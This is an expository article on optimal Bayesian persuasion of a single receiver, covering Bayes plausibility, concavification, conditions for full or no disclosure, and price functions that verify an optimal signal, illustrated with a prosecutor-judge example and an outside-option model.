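# Optimal Bayesian persuasion of a single receiver: convex payoffs, price functions and censorship

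## What does the sender choose, and what limits the choice?

Bayesian persuasion is a problem in economic theory about influencing a decision by controlling information. A sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way, but he cannot pay her, threaten her or change what her actions are worth to her. He can only decide what she will find out. The receiver is rational: she knows that the sender arranged the information to serve his own ends, and she draws the correct inference from whatever she sees. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Bayesian Persuasion*, with applications including courts, lobbying and advertising. A large body of later work fits that form, and Bergemann and Morris survey it in *Information Design*.

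The *state* is the fact that matters to the decision and that neither party knows yet, such as whether a defendant is guilty or how good a product is. Both parties start from the same *prior*, a probability distribution over the states. The sender chooses a *signal*, which is a rule that assigns to each state a message or a lottery over messages, and fixes it before anyone knows the state. The receiver's belief after she sees a message is her *posterior*.

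The sender first chooses the signal publicly. Chance then determines the state, and the signal produces a message. The receiver, who knows the signal and sees the message, updates her prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her given her posterior. If two actions are equally good for her, by convention she takes the one the sender prefers. Without this convention, a best signal might not exist, because the sender would always want to push her belief slightly past the point of indifference.

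### A prosecutor and a judge

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets utility 1 from the just decision and 0 from the unjust one, so she convicts whenever she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor's signal is an investigation. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and the law obliges him to report the full outcome.

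With no investigation, the judge always acquits, because the probability of guilt is 0.3 and she convicts only if it is at least 0.5. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that has two outcomes, g and i. The outcome is always g if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, it is i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7.

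Outcome g has probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Guilty defendants contribute 0.3 to this total, so by Bayes' rule the probability of guilt after g is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction. Outcome i has probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 and occurs only when the defendant is innocent, so the probability of guilt after i is 0. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent. Her belief after each outcome is correct.

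No investigation can make the judge convict more than 60 percent of the time. Her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3, and she convicts only if her posterior is at least 0.5. If she convicts with probability q, the average posterior is at least 0.5q, so q cannot exceed 0.6.

The prosecutor's best investigation gives the judge information but leaves her no better off. Without any investigation, she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. With the prosecutor's best investigation, she is right in all of her acquittals (40 percent of all cases) and half of her convictions (30 percent of all cases), so she is still right 70 percent of the time. Full disclosure would have made her right every time.

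### What commitment means

The result depends on the sender's commitment to his signal. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) distinguish the sender's commitment to disclose everything he learns from his commitment to limit how much he learns. Without the first commitment, the prosecutor could privately see outcome i and report g, so he would report g every time. The judge would expect this, ignore the report, keep her probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit everyone.

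A signal can be interpreted in two formally equivalent ways. It can be an investigation whose result the sender must report, as in the courtroom, or a disclosure rule for a sender who cannot avoid knowing the state. For example, a school may adopt a coarse grading scale even though it knows exactly how its students performed.

Kamenica and Gentzkow justify the assumption by pointing to settings where something outside the model enforces it. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by withholding material evidence favourable to the accused. Major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling any subjects. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test shows the receiver both the test and its result. Rayo and Segal (2009), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, rely on reputation instead.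 An internet advertising platform could gain today by overstating the relevance of its most profitable advertisements, but doing so would hurt its later profits, because it faces a long sequence of users. Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, had already studied a sender who controls a flow of public evidence about two possible states. In a working paper on the same theme, *A Theory of Influence*, any evidence the sender collects automatically becomes public, so he has influence only through deciding whether to collect more.

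These cases support the assumption of honest reporting better than the assumption that the sender can choose any signal. Few forensic laboratories, for example, offer a test that implicates exactly three of every seven innocent people. Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that one can redefine the state as the result of the most informative test available, so that the sender chooses only how much to blur that result. This avoids assuming impossibly accurate tests, but the sender must still be able to blur the result to any degree. Where commitment is weak, the model still gives an upper bound on what the sender could gain in any other communication game with the same preferences.

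### Beliefs that average to the prior

There are too many possible signals to search through directly. The problem is tractable because the sender's payoff depends only on which posteriors the signal produces and how often it produces each. So we can ignore the messages and ask which distributions of posteriors are possible.

Write μ₀(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, τ(s) for the overall probability of message s, and μₛ(ω) for the posterior probability of ω after s. The product τ(s)μₛ(ω) is the probability that the state is ω and the message is s. Adding it up over all messages must give back the probability of ω:

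Σₛ τ(s) μₛ(ω) = μ₀(ω) for every state ω.

A distribution of posteriors that passes this test, so that the average posterior equals the prior, is *Bayes plausible*. Every signal produces a Bayes-plausible distribution. The converse is what makes the idea useful. Given any Bayes-plausible distribution, the sender can build a signal that produces it by sending message s in state ω with probability

τ(s) μₛ(ω) / μ₀(ω).

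Bayes plausibility ensures that these probabilities add up to 1 in each state, and applying Bayes' rule to them gives the posteriors μₛ. In the courtroom example, the target is a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4, which average to the prior of 0.3. The formula then gives signal g a probability of 0.6 × 0.5/0.7 = 3/7 when the defendant is innocent and 0.6 × 0.5/0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty, which matches the investigation described above.

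Bayesian reasoning therefore requires only that the receiver's posteriors average to the prior. Among the distributions of posteriors that meet this condition, called Bayes-plausible, the sender chooses the one with the highest average payoff. That payoff equals the value at the prior of the concave closure of his payoff function, which is the smallest concave function lying on or above it.

This formulation is much older than its present name. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann 1995) collects research that Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns did between 1965 and 1968 under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They studied negotiations in which neither side knew the other's arsenal. In the infinitely repeated games that Aumann and Maschler analysed, the informed player's early moves affect his long-run average payoff only through the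 information they reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the resulting problem as mathematically analogous to their own.

### When only the posterior mean matters

With a continuum of states, a belief is an entire distribution rather than the single number that is enough for two states, so the sender's payoff can't be graphed as a function of beliefs. Most of the theory of optimal signals therefore concentrates on a case in which one number is again enough. The state ω lies in [0,1] and has distribution function F. The receiver's best action depends only on her average estimate of the state, the *posterior mean* m, and so does the sender's expected payoff, u(m). This holds, for example, if the receiver's loss is the squared difference between her action and the state, and the sender only wants the action to be high.

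A signal now matters to the sender only through H, the distribution function of the posterior mean it induces, and he wants to maximise the average of u(m) under H. The mean of H must equal the mean of F, since posteriors average to the prior, but equal means are not enough. For example, let F be uniform on [0,1] and let H put probability 1/2 on m = 0 and 1/2 on m = 1. Both have mean 1/2, but no signal can induce this H. A receiver whose posterior mean is 1 must be certain that the state is 1, and she can't be certain of this half of the time when the state equals 1 with probability zero under the prior.

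The correct condition is that H be a *mean-preserving contraction* of F, a less spread-out distribution with the same mean. The exact test compares integrals:

∫₀ˣ H(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ F(t) dt for every x in [0,1], with equality at x = 1.

The integral on the left equals the average shortfall of m below x, counting the shortfall as zero whenever m exceeds x. When a signal pools states below x with states above x, by sending the same message in all of them, some of the shortfall cancels. So the average shortfall under H cannot exceed the one under F. At x = 1 no state lies above x, so nothing cancels and both sides equal 1 minus the common mean. For the impossible H of the last paragraph, the left side is x/2 and the right side is x²/2. They agree at x = 1, as equal means require, but the inequality fails everywhere between 0 and 1.

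That argument shows that every signal passes the test. The converse, that every H passing the test comes from some signal, is harder to prove, and for a long time the proofs did not show how to construct the signal. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2025), in *Constructive Blackwell's Theorem*, construct one for priors without atoms, under which no single state has positive probability. In state ω the sender draws a number s uniformly from an interval [0, h(ω)], where h is an increasing function computed from F and H, and announces s. A high announcement is possible only in a high state, so s is a noisy lower bound on the state. The construction needs the inequality to hold strictly between the endpoints. Where it holds with equality, the sender divides [0,1] into pieces, announces which piece contains the state, and repeats the construction inside each piece.

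Their worked example takes F uniform and H(x) = 3x² − 2x³ as the target distribution. The test requires x³ − x⁴/2 ≤ x²/2, which rearranges to (1 − x)² ≥ 0 and always holds. The recipe gives h(ω) = ω^(3/2). After an announcement s, the receiver knows that ω is at least s^(2/3) and weighs the remaining states in proportion to ω^(−3/2). The resulting posterior mean is s^(1/3), which has the distribution H.

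Many different signals can induce the same H. With a uniform prior, suppose the sender wants posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability. He can send one message when the state lies between 1/12 and 7/12 and another otherwise. Or he can send the message that induces 1/3 in every state below 1/3 and, with probability 1/4, in each state above it, and send the other message the rest of the time. Since his payoff depends only on m, he is indifferent between the two signals.

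There is some disagreement over whom to credit for the characterisation, though it doesn't affect the integral test itself. Economists often cite a 1965 theorem of Volker Strassen, as Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) do in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, objects that Strassen proved a different result. Strassen showed that some pair of random variables exists with distributions H and F and the right relation between them, so the modeller can choose the state along with the signal. In a persuasion problem, the state is given and the sender chooses only the signal. Sinander proves the version that economists need, for any setting with a source of randomness independent of the state, and traces forms of it to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929 and David Blackwell in 1951.

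### Signals as curves in a band

The integral test also lets us draw the sender's options as curves. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) represents each signal by the integral of its distribution function, ∫₀ˣ H(t) dt, plotted against x. The curve is convex because its slope, H(x), never decreases. Full disclosure makes H equal to F and gives the highest possible curve. No disclosure puts all the probability on the prior mean E[ω] and gives the lowest curve, which is zero up to E[ω] and then rises with slope 1. A convex curve can be produced by some signal if and only if it lies between these two.

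For a uniform prior, the top of the band is x²/2 and the bottom is the larger of 0 and x − 1/2. A signal that reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/2 produces posterior means of 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability. Its curve is flat up to 1/4, has slope 1/2 from there to 3/4, and has slope 1 afterwards. Each kink marks a posterior mean that occurs with positive probability, and the jump in slope is that probability. The curve touches the top of the band at x = 1/2 because the signal never mixes states from the two sides of 1/2. Where a curve follows the top over an interval, the signal reveals every state in that interval exactly.

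### A receiver with an outside option

So far u has been an arbitrary function of the posterior mean. The most common way to derive it, set out by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, starts from a receiver who accepts or rejects a proposal. The state ω is the proposal's value to her. By accepting she gives up an outside option worth r, which also lies in [0,1] and which only she knows. The sender knows just its distribution function G, with density g, and r is independent of ω. Accepting yields her m − r on average and rejecting yields zero, so she accepts if m is at least r. If the sender gets 1 from acceptance and 0 from rejection, his expected payoff at posterior mean m is the probability that r is no greater than m:

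u(m) = G(m).

The sender's payoff then has the same shape as the distribution of outside options. Rayo and Segal had earlier used a receiver of this kind, with r uniform on [0,1]. In the model with a single state, that assumption would give the sender the same expected payoff from every signal, because u(m) = m and the average of m is always E[ω]. Their sender can still gain from managing information because his prospects differ in profitability as well as in value to the receiver. He does so by pooling profitable but less relevant prospects with relevant but less profitable ones.

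The supplement to *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) uses the integral of 1 − H from x upwards, which differs from the curve above only by the straight line E[ω] − x. Its height at r is the expected payoff of a receiver whose outside option is r, so a higher curve is better for the receiver whatever her outside option. With a uniform prior, a receiver with r = 1/2 expects 0 under no disclosure and 1/8 under full disclosure.

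Kolotilin and his co-authors show that, with two actions, the sender gains nothing by first asking the receiver for her outside option and then offering her a signal to suit it, because a single signal for everyone can achieve anything a menu of signals can. With three or more actions, a menu can be worth more to the sender.

A specific case makes it possible to compare signals in numbers. Let F be uniform on [0,1] and let G(r) = 3r² − 2r³, so that the density g(r) = 6r(1 − r) is a hump with its peak at 1/2 and middling outside options are the most common. (G happens to have the same formula as the target H in the example of Arieli and colleagues, but here it describes the receiver's alternatives.) Under full disclosure the posterior mean is the state itself, and the sender's expected payoff is

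∫₀¹ (3m² − 2m³) dm = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

Under no disclosure the posterior mean is always 1/2, and his payoff is G(1/2) = 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

The tie arises because G(m) + G(1 − m) = 1 for every m. A signal that makes m and 1 − m equally likely therefore gives the sender an average of 0.5 from each such pair. Any H that is symmetric around 1/2 gives him exactly 0.5, including the one produced by announcing only whether the state is above or below 1/2. To get more, he has to treat high states differently from low ones.

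## How does concavification find the best signal, and when is it all or nothing?

Let U(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and takes her best action. If only the posterior mean matters, U(μ) is u(m), where m is the mean of μ. *Concavification* constructs the concave closure of U to find the Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors with the highest average payoff, whatever the shape of U. With two states, the concave closure can be drawn by hand on a graph of U.

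### The concave closure

With two states, a belief is a single number, the probability of one of them, and U is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. Consider a chord joining two points on the curve, one on each side of the prior. The sender can induce exactly the two beliefs at its endpoints, and Bayes plausibility fixes how often each occurs, because they must average to the prior. His expected payoff is the height of the chord at the prior. With two messages, he therefore does best by choosing the chord that is highest at the prior, or by revealing nothing if no chord passes above the curve there. The best payoff at each prior, plotted over all priors, is the concave closure, written cav U.

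In general, let C(μ) be the highest average payoff the sender can get by splitting the belief μ into posteriors that average to μ. We want to show that C is the smallest concave function lying on or above U.

C is never below U, because the sender can leave the belief as it is. C is also concave. If μ is a weighted average of two beliefs μ₁ and μ₂, the sender can split μ into these two and then split each of them in the best way, so C(μ) is at least the weighted average of C(μ₁) and C(μ₂). Finally, take any other concave function K that lies on or above U, and any posteriors μₛ with probabilities τ(s) that average to μ. Then

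Σₛ τ(s) U(μₛ) ≤ Σₛ τ(s) K(μₛ) ≤ K(μ).

The first inequality holds because K is at least U, and the second because K is concave. No splitting of μ yields more than K(μ), so C(μ) ≤ K(μ). Therefore C = cav U, and the sender's best payoff is cav U(μ₀), the value of the concave closure at the prior.

Some signal attains this height because, by convention, the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. In their web appendix, Kamenica and Gentzkow extend the result to infinitely many states. They also show that when the number of states is finite, the sender never needs more messages than there are states. He also never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, since he can merge all messages that lead to the same action into one recommendation to take it.

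In the courtroom example, let μ be the probability of guilt. U is a step function, equal to 0 for μ below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The highest chord over any prior below 0.5 runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), so cav U(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 above that. At the prior of 0.3, cav U is 0.6. The chord touches the graph of U at 0 and 0.5, which are the prosecutor's best posteriors. They average to 0.3 only with weights 0.4 and 0.6. If the prior were 0.5 or more, cav U and U would coincide and the prosecutor would gain nothing from sending a signal.

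Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, reach the concave closure from above by looking for the straight line that is lowest at the prior among all those that lie on or above U everywhere. For the prosecutor this is the line 2μ, whose height at 0.3 is again 0.6. They show that the lowest line and the highest chord always reach or approach the same height at the prior, which is the starting point for price functions.

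### When persuasion helps

The sender gains from persuasion exactly when cav U(μ₀) is greater than U(μ₀). Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that does not require constructing cav U. The default is the action the receiver takes without any information. There is *information the sender would share* if, at some belief μ, he prefers the action the receiver would take with that belief to the default. The receiver's preference is *discrete* at the prior if the default beats every other action by at least some fixed margin. The sender can't gain from persuasion if there is no information he would share, and he always gains if there is such information and the receiver's preference is discrete at the prior.

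If there is no belief that the sender would share, he cannot gain, because every message would lead to an action that he likes no better than the default. Suppose instead that he would share some belief μₕ. Because the default wins by a margin at the prior, the receiver still takes it at nearby beliefs. She therefore takes it at some belief μₗ that lies just beyond the prior on the straight line from μₕ through the prior. The prior lies between μₗ and μₕ, so the sender can induce these two beliefs. At μₗ he gets the default's payoff, and at μₕ he gets more than the default would give him there. This works even if his payoff depends on the state. His expected payoff from a fixed action is linear in the belief, so the default's payoffs at μₗ and μₕ average to its payoff at the prior.

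For the prosecutor, μₕ could be 0.5 and μₗ 0.2. These average to 0.3 with weights 1/3 and 2/3, so the judge convicts a third of the time instead of never. The test shows that the prosecutor can gain, but this signal is far from the best one.

With finitely many actions, almost every prior satisfies the discreteness condition, because the receiver is exactly indifferent between two actions only at a negligible set of beliefs. With a continuum of actions, such as a price or a tax rate, the condition typically fails, because there are always other actions almost as good as the default, and the test then cannot be used. The two cases differ less than this suggests, since Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows.

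### Certainty and indifference

Two features of the prosecutor's best investigation hold much more widely. The judge is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, and she is indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the certainty property for any action that the sender likes least in every state. If a best signal ever leads the receiver to take such an action, she must be certain that it is the right one for her. If she instead gave some probability to a state in which she would do something else, the sender could reveal that state whenever it occurs and send the old message otherwise. In the revealed state she would take an action he prefers. After the old message she might also change her action, but this could not hurt him because the old action was already his least favourite. The original signal was therefore not the best. When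 μₗ = 0.2, as above, a fifth of the defendants whom the judge acquits are guilty, and the prosecutor gains by exposing them.

The indifference property applies to *interior* beliefs, which rule out no state. If there are finitely many actions and the sender gains from persuasion, the receiver is indifferent between two actions at any interior belief that a best signal induces. The courtroom example shows why. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after outcome g, the prosecutor could let a few more innocent defendants produce g, and she would still convict. The property can fail if the sender's payoff depends on the state in such a way that he is exactly indifferent about such a shift. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude this case by assumption, noting that any slight change in his payoffs would remove it. A belief that leads the receiver to take the sender's favorite action must also leave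 her indifferent, even if it isn't interior.

These properties nearly solve some problems on their own. Suppose a car dealer wants to sell to a customer whose value for the car, ω, is uniform on [0,1], and whose outside option is worth 3/4, which the dealer knows. Without more information she won't buy, because her expected value is 1/2. Indifference requires that her posterior mean is exactly 3/4 when she buys, and certainty requires that when she doesn't buy, she is sure the car is worth less than 3/4 to her. A test drive that reveals only whether ω is above or below 1/2 meets both requirements, and she buys with probability 1/2. No signal can raise that probability, because even the highest half of values average only 3/4. The dealer's recommendation is credible because he admits when ω is below 1/2. When she buys, she gains nothing on average over her outside option.

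The indifference property depends on the sender knowing what the receiver will do at each belief. If the receiver's outside option is private, as in the model with distribution G, U usually has no jumps, and there is no threshold to which the sender can move the receiver's belief.

Every best signal induces only posteriors μₛ at which U(μₛ) equals cav U(μₛ), because otherwise the sender could split the posterior again and do better. So once he sees the result of his investigation, he doesn't want to run another public one. As long as he must report whatever he finds, committing to limit how much he learns is therefore less demanding than it looks.

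### Convex and concave payoffs

We can find the best signal without drawing anything when the sender's payoff, as a function of the posterior, is convex or concave. A function is convex if its value at an average of points is never more than the average of its values at those points, and concave if it is never less. This is Jensen's inequality, and it applies directly to posteriors.

Let δ_ω be the belief that the state is certainly ω. Any belief μ is an average of these certainties with weights μ(ω). If U is convex, then

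U(μ) ≤ Σ_ω μ(ω) U(δ_ω) for every belief μ.

For any signal, we can average this inequality over the posteriors. The left side becomes the sender's payoff from the signal, and the right side becomes Σ_ω μ₀(ω) U(δ_ω), his payoff from full disclosure. Full disclosure is therefore optimal. If U is concave, the average of U(μₛ) is at most U(μ₀), because the posteriors average to μ₀. No disclosure is then optimal. If U is strictly convex or strictly concave, the best signal is unique.

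In the outside-option model u = G, so u is convex if the density g is increasing, meaning that good outside options are more common than poor ones. Raising the posterior mean then wins over more receivers than lowering it by the same amount loses, so the sender gains from spreading out posterior means. For example, with G(r) = r² and a uniform prior, full disclosure gives the sender ∫₀¹ m² dm = 1/3, while no disclosure gives G(1/2) = 1/4. With G(r) = 2r − r² and the same prior, poor outside options are more common and the ranking reverses, since no disclosure gives 3/4 and full disclosure gives 2/3.

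Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same reasoning to ask when a lobby would pay for an honest study. A politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the state ω, the socially best policy. She loses the squared distance between the two, so she chooses her posterior mean m. The lobby wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)b, where b is some fixed policy greater than 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much its ideal moves with the state. It too loses the squared distance from its ideal. Expanding the square, its expected payoff is

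(2α − 1)m² + terms whose average is the same under every signal.

If α is above 1/2, the payoff is strictly convex in the posterior mean and the lobby commissions a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2 it commissions none, and at exactly 1/2 it is indifferent. How extreme b is doesn't affect this choice, because however far the lobby's favourite policy lies from anything the politician would choose, the loss this distance causes is the same on average whatever she learns.

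A slanted study is never the best choice in this example, which fits poorly with the observation that industry-funded research tends to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that in such cases the audience is not fully rational, the lobby can't commit to reporting honestly, or the lobby's payoff has a different shape. The result depends heavily on the quadratic payoffs, so the example is better evidence about the role of α and b than about the studies lobbies actually fund.

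### The exact condition for full disclosure

Full disclosure can be optimal even if U is not convex. The proof used only the displayed inequality, which compares U at each belief with U at the certainties that make up that belief, not with U at other uncertain beliefs. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that this inequality is always sufficient for full disclosure to be optimal, and that it is also necessary if the prior has full support (it rules out no state) and U is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded).

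With finitely many states, proving necessity doesn't require the bound on the slope. Suppose some belief μ violates the inequality. If every state has positive prior probability, the sender can induce μ with a small probability ε and reveal the state the rest of the time, because εμ(ω) is below the prior probability of every state ω when ε is small enough. His payoff then exceeds the payoff from full disclosure by ε[U(μ) − Σ_ω μ(ω) U(δ_ω)], which is positive.

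With two states, full disclosure is optimal if U lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) proves this case separately and shows that if U rises above the line anywhere, full disclosure is not optimal at any interior prior.

Such a payoff can be far from convex. Suppose the judge has three verdicts. She convicts on the full charge only if guilt is certain, convicts on a lesser charge, worth 0.4 to the prosecutor, if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 but below 1, and otherwise acquits. U is then 0 below 0.5, 0.4 from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and 1 at 1. The jump at 0.5 makes U non-convex, but U never rises above the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1. At a prior of 0.3, full disclosure gives the prosecutor 0.3, while his old investigation would give him only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

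When the payoff depends only on the posterior mean, the condition becomes u(m) ≤ E[u(ω)] for every belief, where m is the mean of that belief and the expectation is taken under it. Consider a belief that puts probability q on state x and 1 − q on state y:

u(qx + (1 − q)y) ≤ q u(x) + (1 − q) u(y).

If the possible states fill the interval [0,1], then x and y can be any two points in it, so the inequality is the definition of convexity. Conversely, if u is convex, Jensen's inequality gives the condition for all other beliefs. So in the mean-based case with an interval of states, full disclosure is optimal if and only if u is convex. If the states have gaps between them, u needs to satisfy the inequality only for values of x and y that can occur, which is a weaker requirement.

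Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, show that checking pairs of states is enough to establish that full disclosure is optimal in a much larger class of problems, where the receiver's best action need not equal her posterior mean and the sender's payoff may depend on the state. The sender never needs a message that pools more than two states in these problems. So full disclosure is optimal if, for every pair of states, he prefers separating them to pooling them in any proportions.

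The running example fails the test. G(r) = 3r² − 2r³ is convex up to 1/2 and concave above it. Pooling the states 1/2 and 1 in equal proportions gives a posterior mean of 3/4 and a payoff of G(3/4) ≈ 0.844, while revealing them gives an average payoff of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The sender therefore wants to pool at least some of the high states.

Dworczak and Kolotilin show that no disclosure is optimal exactly when some linear function of beliefs equals U at the prior and is nowhere below U. With two states, this function is a straight line that touches the graph of U at the prior and never passes below the graph. Whether such a line exists depends on the prior, whereas the condition for full disclosure is the same for all priors with full support. The prosecutor's payoff is not concave, but at a prior of 0.6 the horizontal line at height 1 meets the condition, so revealing nothing is optimal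 for him. Kolotilin and colleagues show in their paper on censorship that u must be concave for no disclosure to be optimal at every prior density.

### A sender who shares the receiver's interests

The receiver's expected utility is always convex in her belief. For any fixed action, her expected utility is an average of her utilities in the different states, weighted by her beliefs, so it is linear in the belief. She picks the action with the highest expected utility, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. A sender with the same utility as the receiver therefore has a convex U, so full disclosure is optimal for him.

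The judge is right with probability 1 − μ if she acquits and μ if she convicts, so her value is the larger of the two, a V-shaped function with its lowest point at 0.5. The prosecutor's best investigation is worth nothing to her because its posteriors, 0 and 0.5, both lie on the left arm of the V. Her value is linear there, so its average across the posteriors is 0.7, her value at the prior. Information helps her only if it sometimes makes her strictly prefer a different action from the one she would choose at the prior.

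In the outside-option model, the receiver's expected payoff at posterior mean m, averaged over her possible outside options, is

∫₀ᵐ (m − r) g(r) dr = ∫₀ᵐ G(r) dr,

a formula that Kolotilin and colleagues use to describe a sender who gives some weight to the receiver's welfare. Its slope is G(m), which never decreases, so it is convex for every G. In the running example it equals m³ − m⁴/2. The receiver expects 0.15 under full disclosure and about 0.094 under none. The sender, who cares only about acceptance, gets 0.5 either way.

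### Why concavifying over means is not enough

Drawing U works for two states and, with some effort, for three, where beliefs form a triangle and U is a surface above it. With n states, beliefs have n − 1 dimensions, and with a continuum of states they have infinitely many. The theorem about the height of cav U remains true, but it is no longer a practical way to find the best signal. Vohra, Toikka and Vohra (2023) reformulate the problem so that the computation needed to find a best signal grows with the number of actions and the size of the input, and not directly with the number of states. A computer may therefore solve a problem that nobody can draw, but we can't tell from its answer for one set of numbers which features of the payoff produced it.

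When only the posterior mean matters, u(m) has a single argument, so we can draw it and construct its concave closure, cav u, in the usual way, but the sender may not be able to achieve the resulting payoff. In the running example, the highest chord over the prior mean of 1/2 starts at the origin and ends where it is tangent to the graph of G. Tangency requires G(m)/m = g(m), or 3m − 2m² = 6m − 6m², which gives m = 3/4. The chord has slope G(3/4)/(3/4) = 9/8, so its height at 1/2 is 9/16 = 0.5625. To obtain this payoff, the sender would have to induce a posterior mean of 0 with probability 1/3 and a posterior mean of 3/4 with probability 2/3.

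No signal does this when the prior is uniform, because a posterior mean of 0 requires certainty of a state that has probability zero. The chord construction uses only the prior's mean.

If the state could only be 0 or 1, with equal probability, the shortcut would be exact, because the posterior mean would be the probability of state 1 and so would determine the belief. The sender could reach 0.5625 by revealing two-thirds of the cases in which the state is 0 and pooling everything else. With three states, the shortcut can fail. Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example with states −1, 0 and 1 and u(m) = m². The concave closure over means is 1 everywhere, from a chord joining −1 and 1. Full disclosure is optimal because u is convex, but it gives 0 when the state is 0, so the best payoff is 2/3 if the three states are equally likely.

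In general, cav u at the prior mean is an upper bound on the sender's payoff, and it can be well above what the sender can achieve. For the car dealer, concavifying over means gives sales to 2/3 of customers, but he can sell to at most 1/2.

The shortcut does correctly show whether persuasion helps at all. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains from some signal if and only if cav u is above u at the prior mean. Their proof mixes the infeasible split with another belief that has the prior's mean. In the three-state example with equal probabilities, the sender induces posterior means of −1 and 1 with total probability 2/3 and makes the receiver certain of 0 otherwise. Certainty of 0 has the same mean as the prior, so it gives the sender the same payoff as no disclosure. He therefore still gains from the mixture, but by less than the chord would give. In the running example, the shortcut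 gives 0.5625, which is above G(1/2) = 0.5, so some signal beats no disclosure.

One such signal announces only whether the state is in the lowest third. The posterior means are then 1/6 and 2/3, and the sender's payoff is about 0.519. If he also reveals the exact state whenever it is in the lowest third, where u is convex, his payoff rises to about 0.525. The best payoff therefore lies between 0.525 and 0.5625. Finding it requires an upper bound that uses the whole prior distribution, not just its mean. The price functions in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) provide such a bound.

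## How can a price function prove that a signal is optimal?

Dworczak and Martini assign a price to every posterior mean, choosing the prices so that no signal can give the sender an expected payoff above the expected price under the prior. A signal whose expected payoff equals this bound is therefore optimal.

### The persuasion economy

The prices belong to an imaginary market in which each posterior mean m is a separate good. A unit of good m gives the sender the payoff u(m). He is the only consumer, and his endowment is the prior. With F uniform on [0,1], for example, he starts with an equal amount of every good. He can sell what he owns at the going prices p(m) and spend the proceeds on other goods, so he can afford a distribution H of posterior means if

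∫ p(m) dH(m) ≤ ∫ p(ω) dF(ω).

The only other participant in Dworczak and Martini's economy is a firm that can only pool states. It can buy half a unit of state 0.2 and half a unit of state 0.8 and turn them into one unit of 0.5. It can't do the reverse, because a receiver who knows only that the state averages 0.5 doesn't know whether it is 0.2 or 0.8.

The firm's technology forces prices to be convex. Suppose that a unit of 0.5 cost more than half a unit of 0.2 and half a unit of 0.8 together. The firm would then make a profit on every unit it pooled and would want to pool without limit, so the market could not clear. In equilibrium, therefore,

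p(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λp(x) + (1 − λ)p(y)

for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1, which is the definition of convexity. At convex prices the firm never makes a profit. It breaks even only if it pools states between which p is a straight line.

If we measure prices in units of the sender's payoff, the price p(m) of each good must be at least the payoff u(m) it gives him. He buys only goods for which the two are equal, since any other good would cost more than it gives him. By the first welfare theorem, a standard result in economics, a market equilibrium leaves no gains unexploited, so the sender ends up with the best distribution that pooling can produce from the prior.

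### The verification theorem

None of this requires a real market. Once we have the prices, we can forget the economy and check them directly. Let H be a mean-preserving contraction of F, so that some signal induces it, and let p be a convex function on [0,1]. Then H is optimal if

p(m) ≥ u(m) for every m in [0,1],

p(m) = u(m) for every m in the support of H, and

∫ p dH = ∫ p dF.

The support of H is, roughly, the set of posterior means that the signal induces. To prove the theorem, let K be the distribution of posterior means under any signal at all. Then

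∫ u dK ≤ ∫ p dK ≤ ∫ p dF.

The left-hand inequality holds because u never exceeds p. The right-hand one follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that if a message has posterior mean m, then p(m) is at most the average of p(ω) over the states that the message pools. Averaging this bound over all messages gives ∫ p dF, because posteriors average to the prior F. So no signal gives the sender more than ∫ p dF. Under H both inequalities hold with equality, so H achieves this bound and is optimal.

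The left-hand equality fails if the signal puts any probability on posterior means at which p exceeds u. The right-hand equality holds only if each message pools states within a stretch where p is straight. To see why, take a message with posterior mean m and draw a line that touches p at m and never passes above it. The line's average over the pooled states is p(m), so the average of p over those states is larger than p(m) unless p coincides with the line at all of them, apart from a set of probability zero.

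The proof does not require u to be continuous. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) points out, for states that may have several dimensions, that the proof also doesn't depend on any theorem about whether a suitable p exists. Finding such a p is enough to prove that the signal is optimal.

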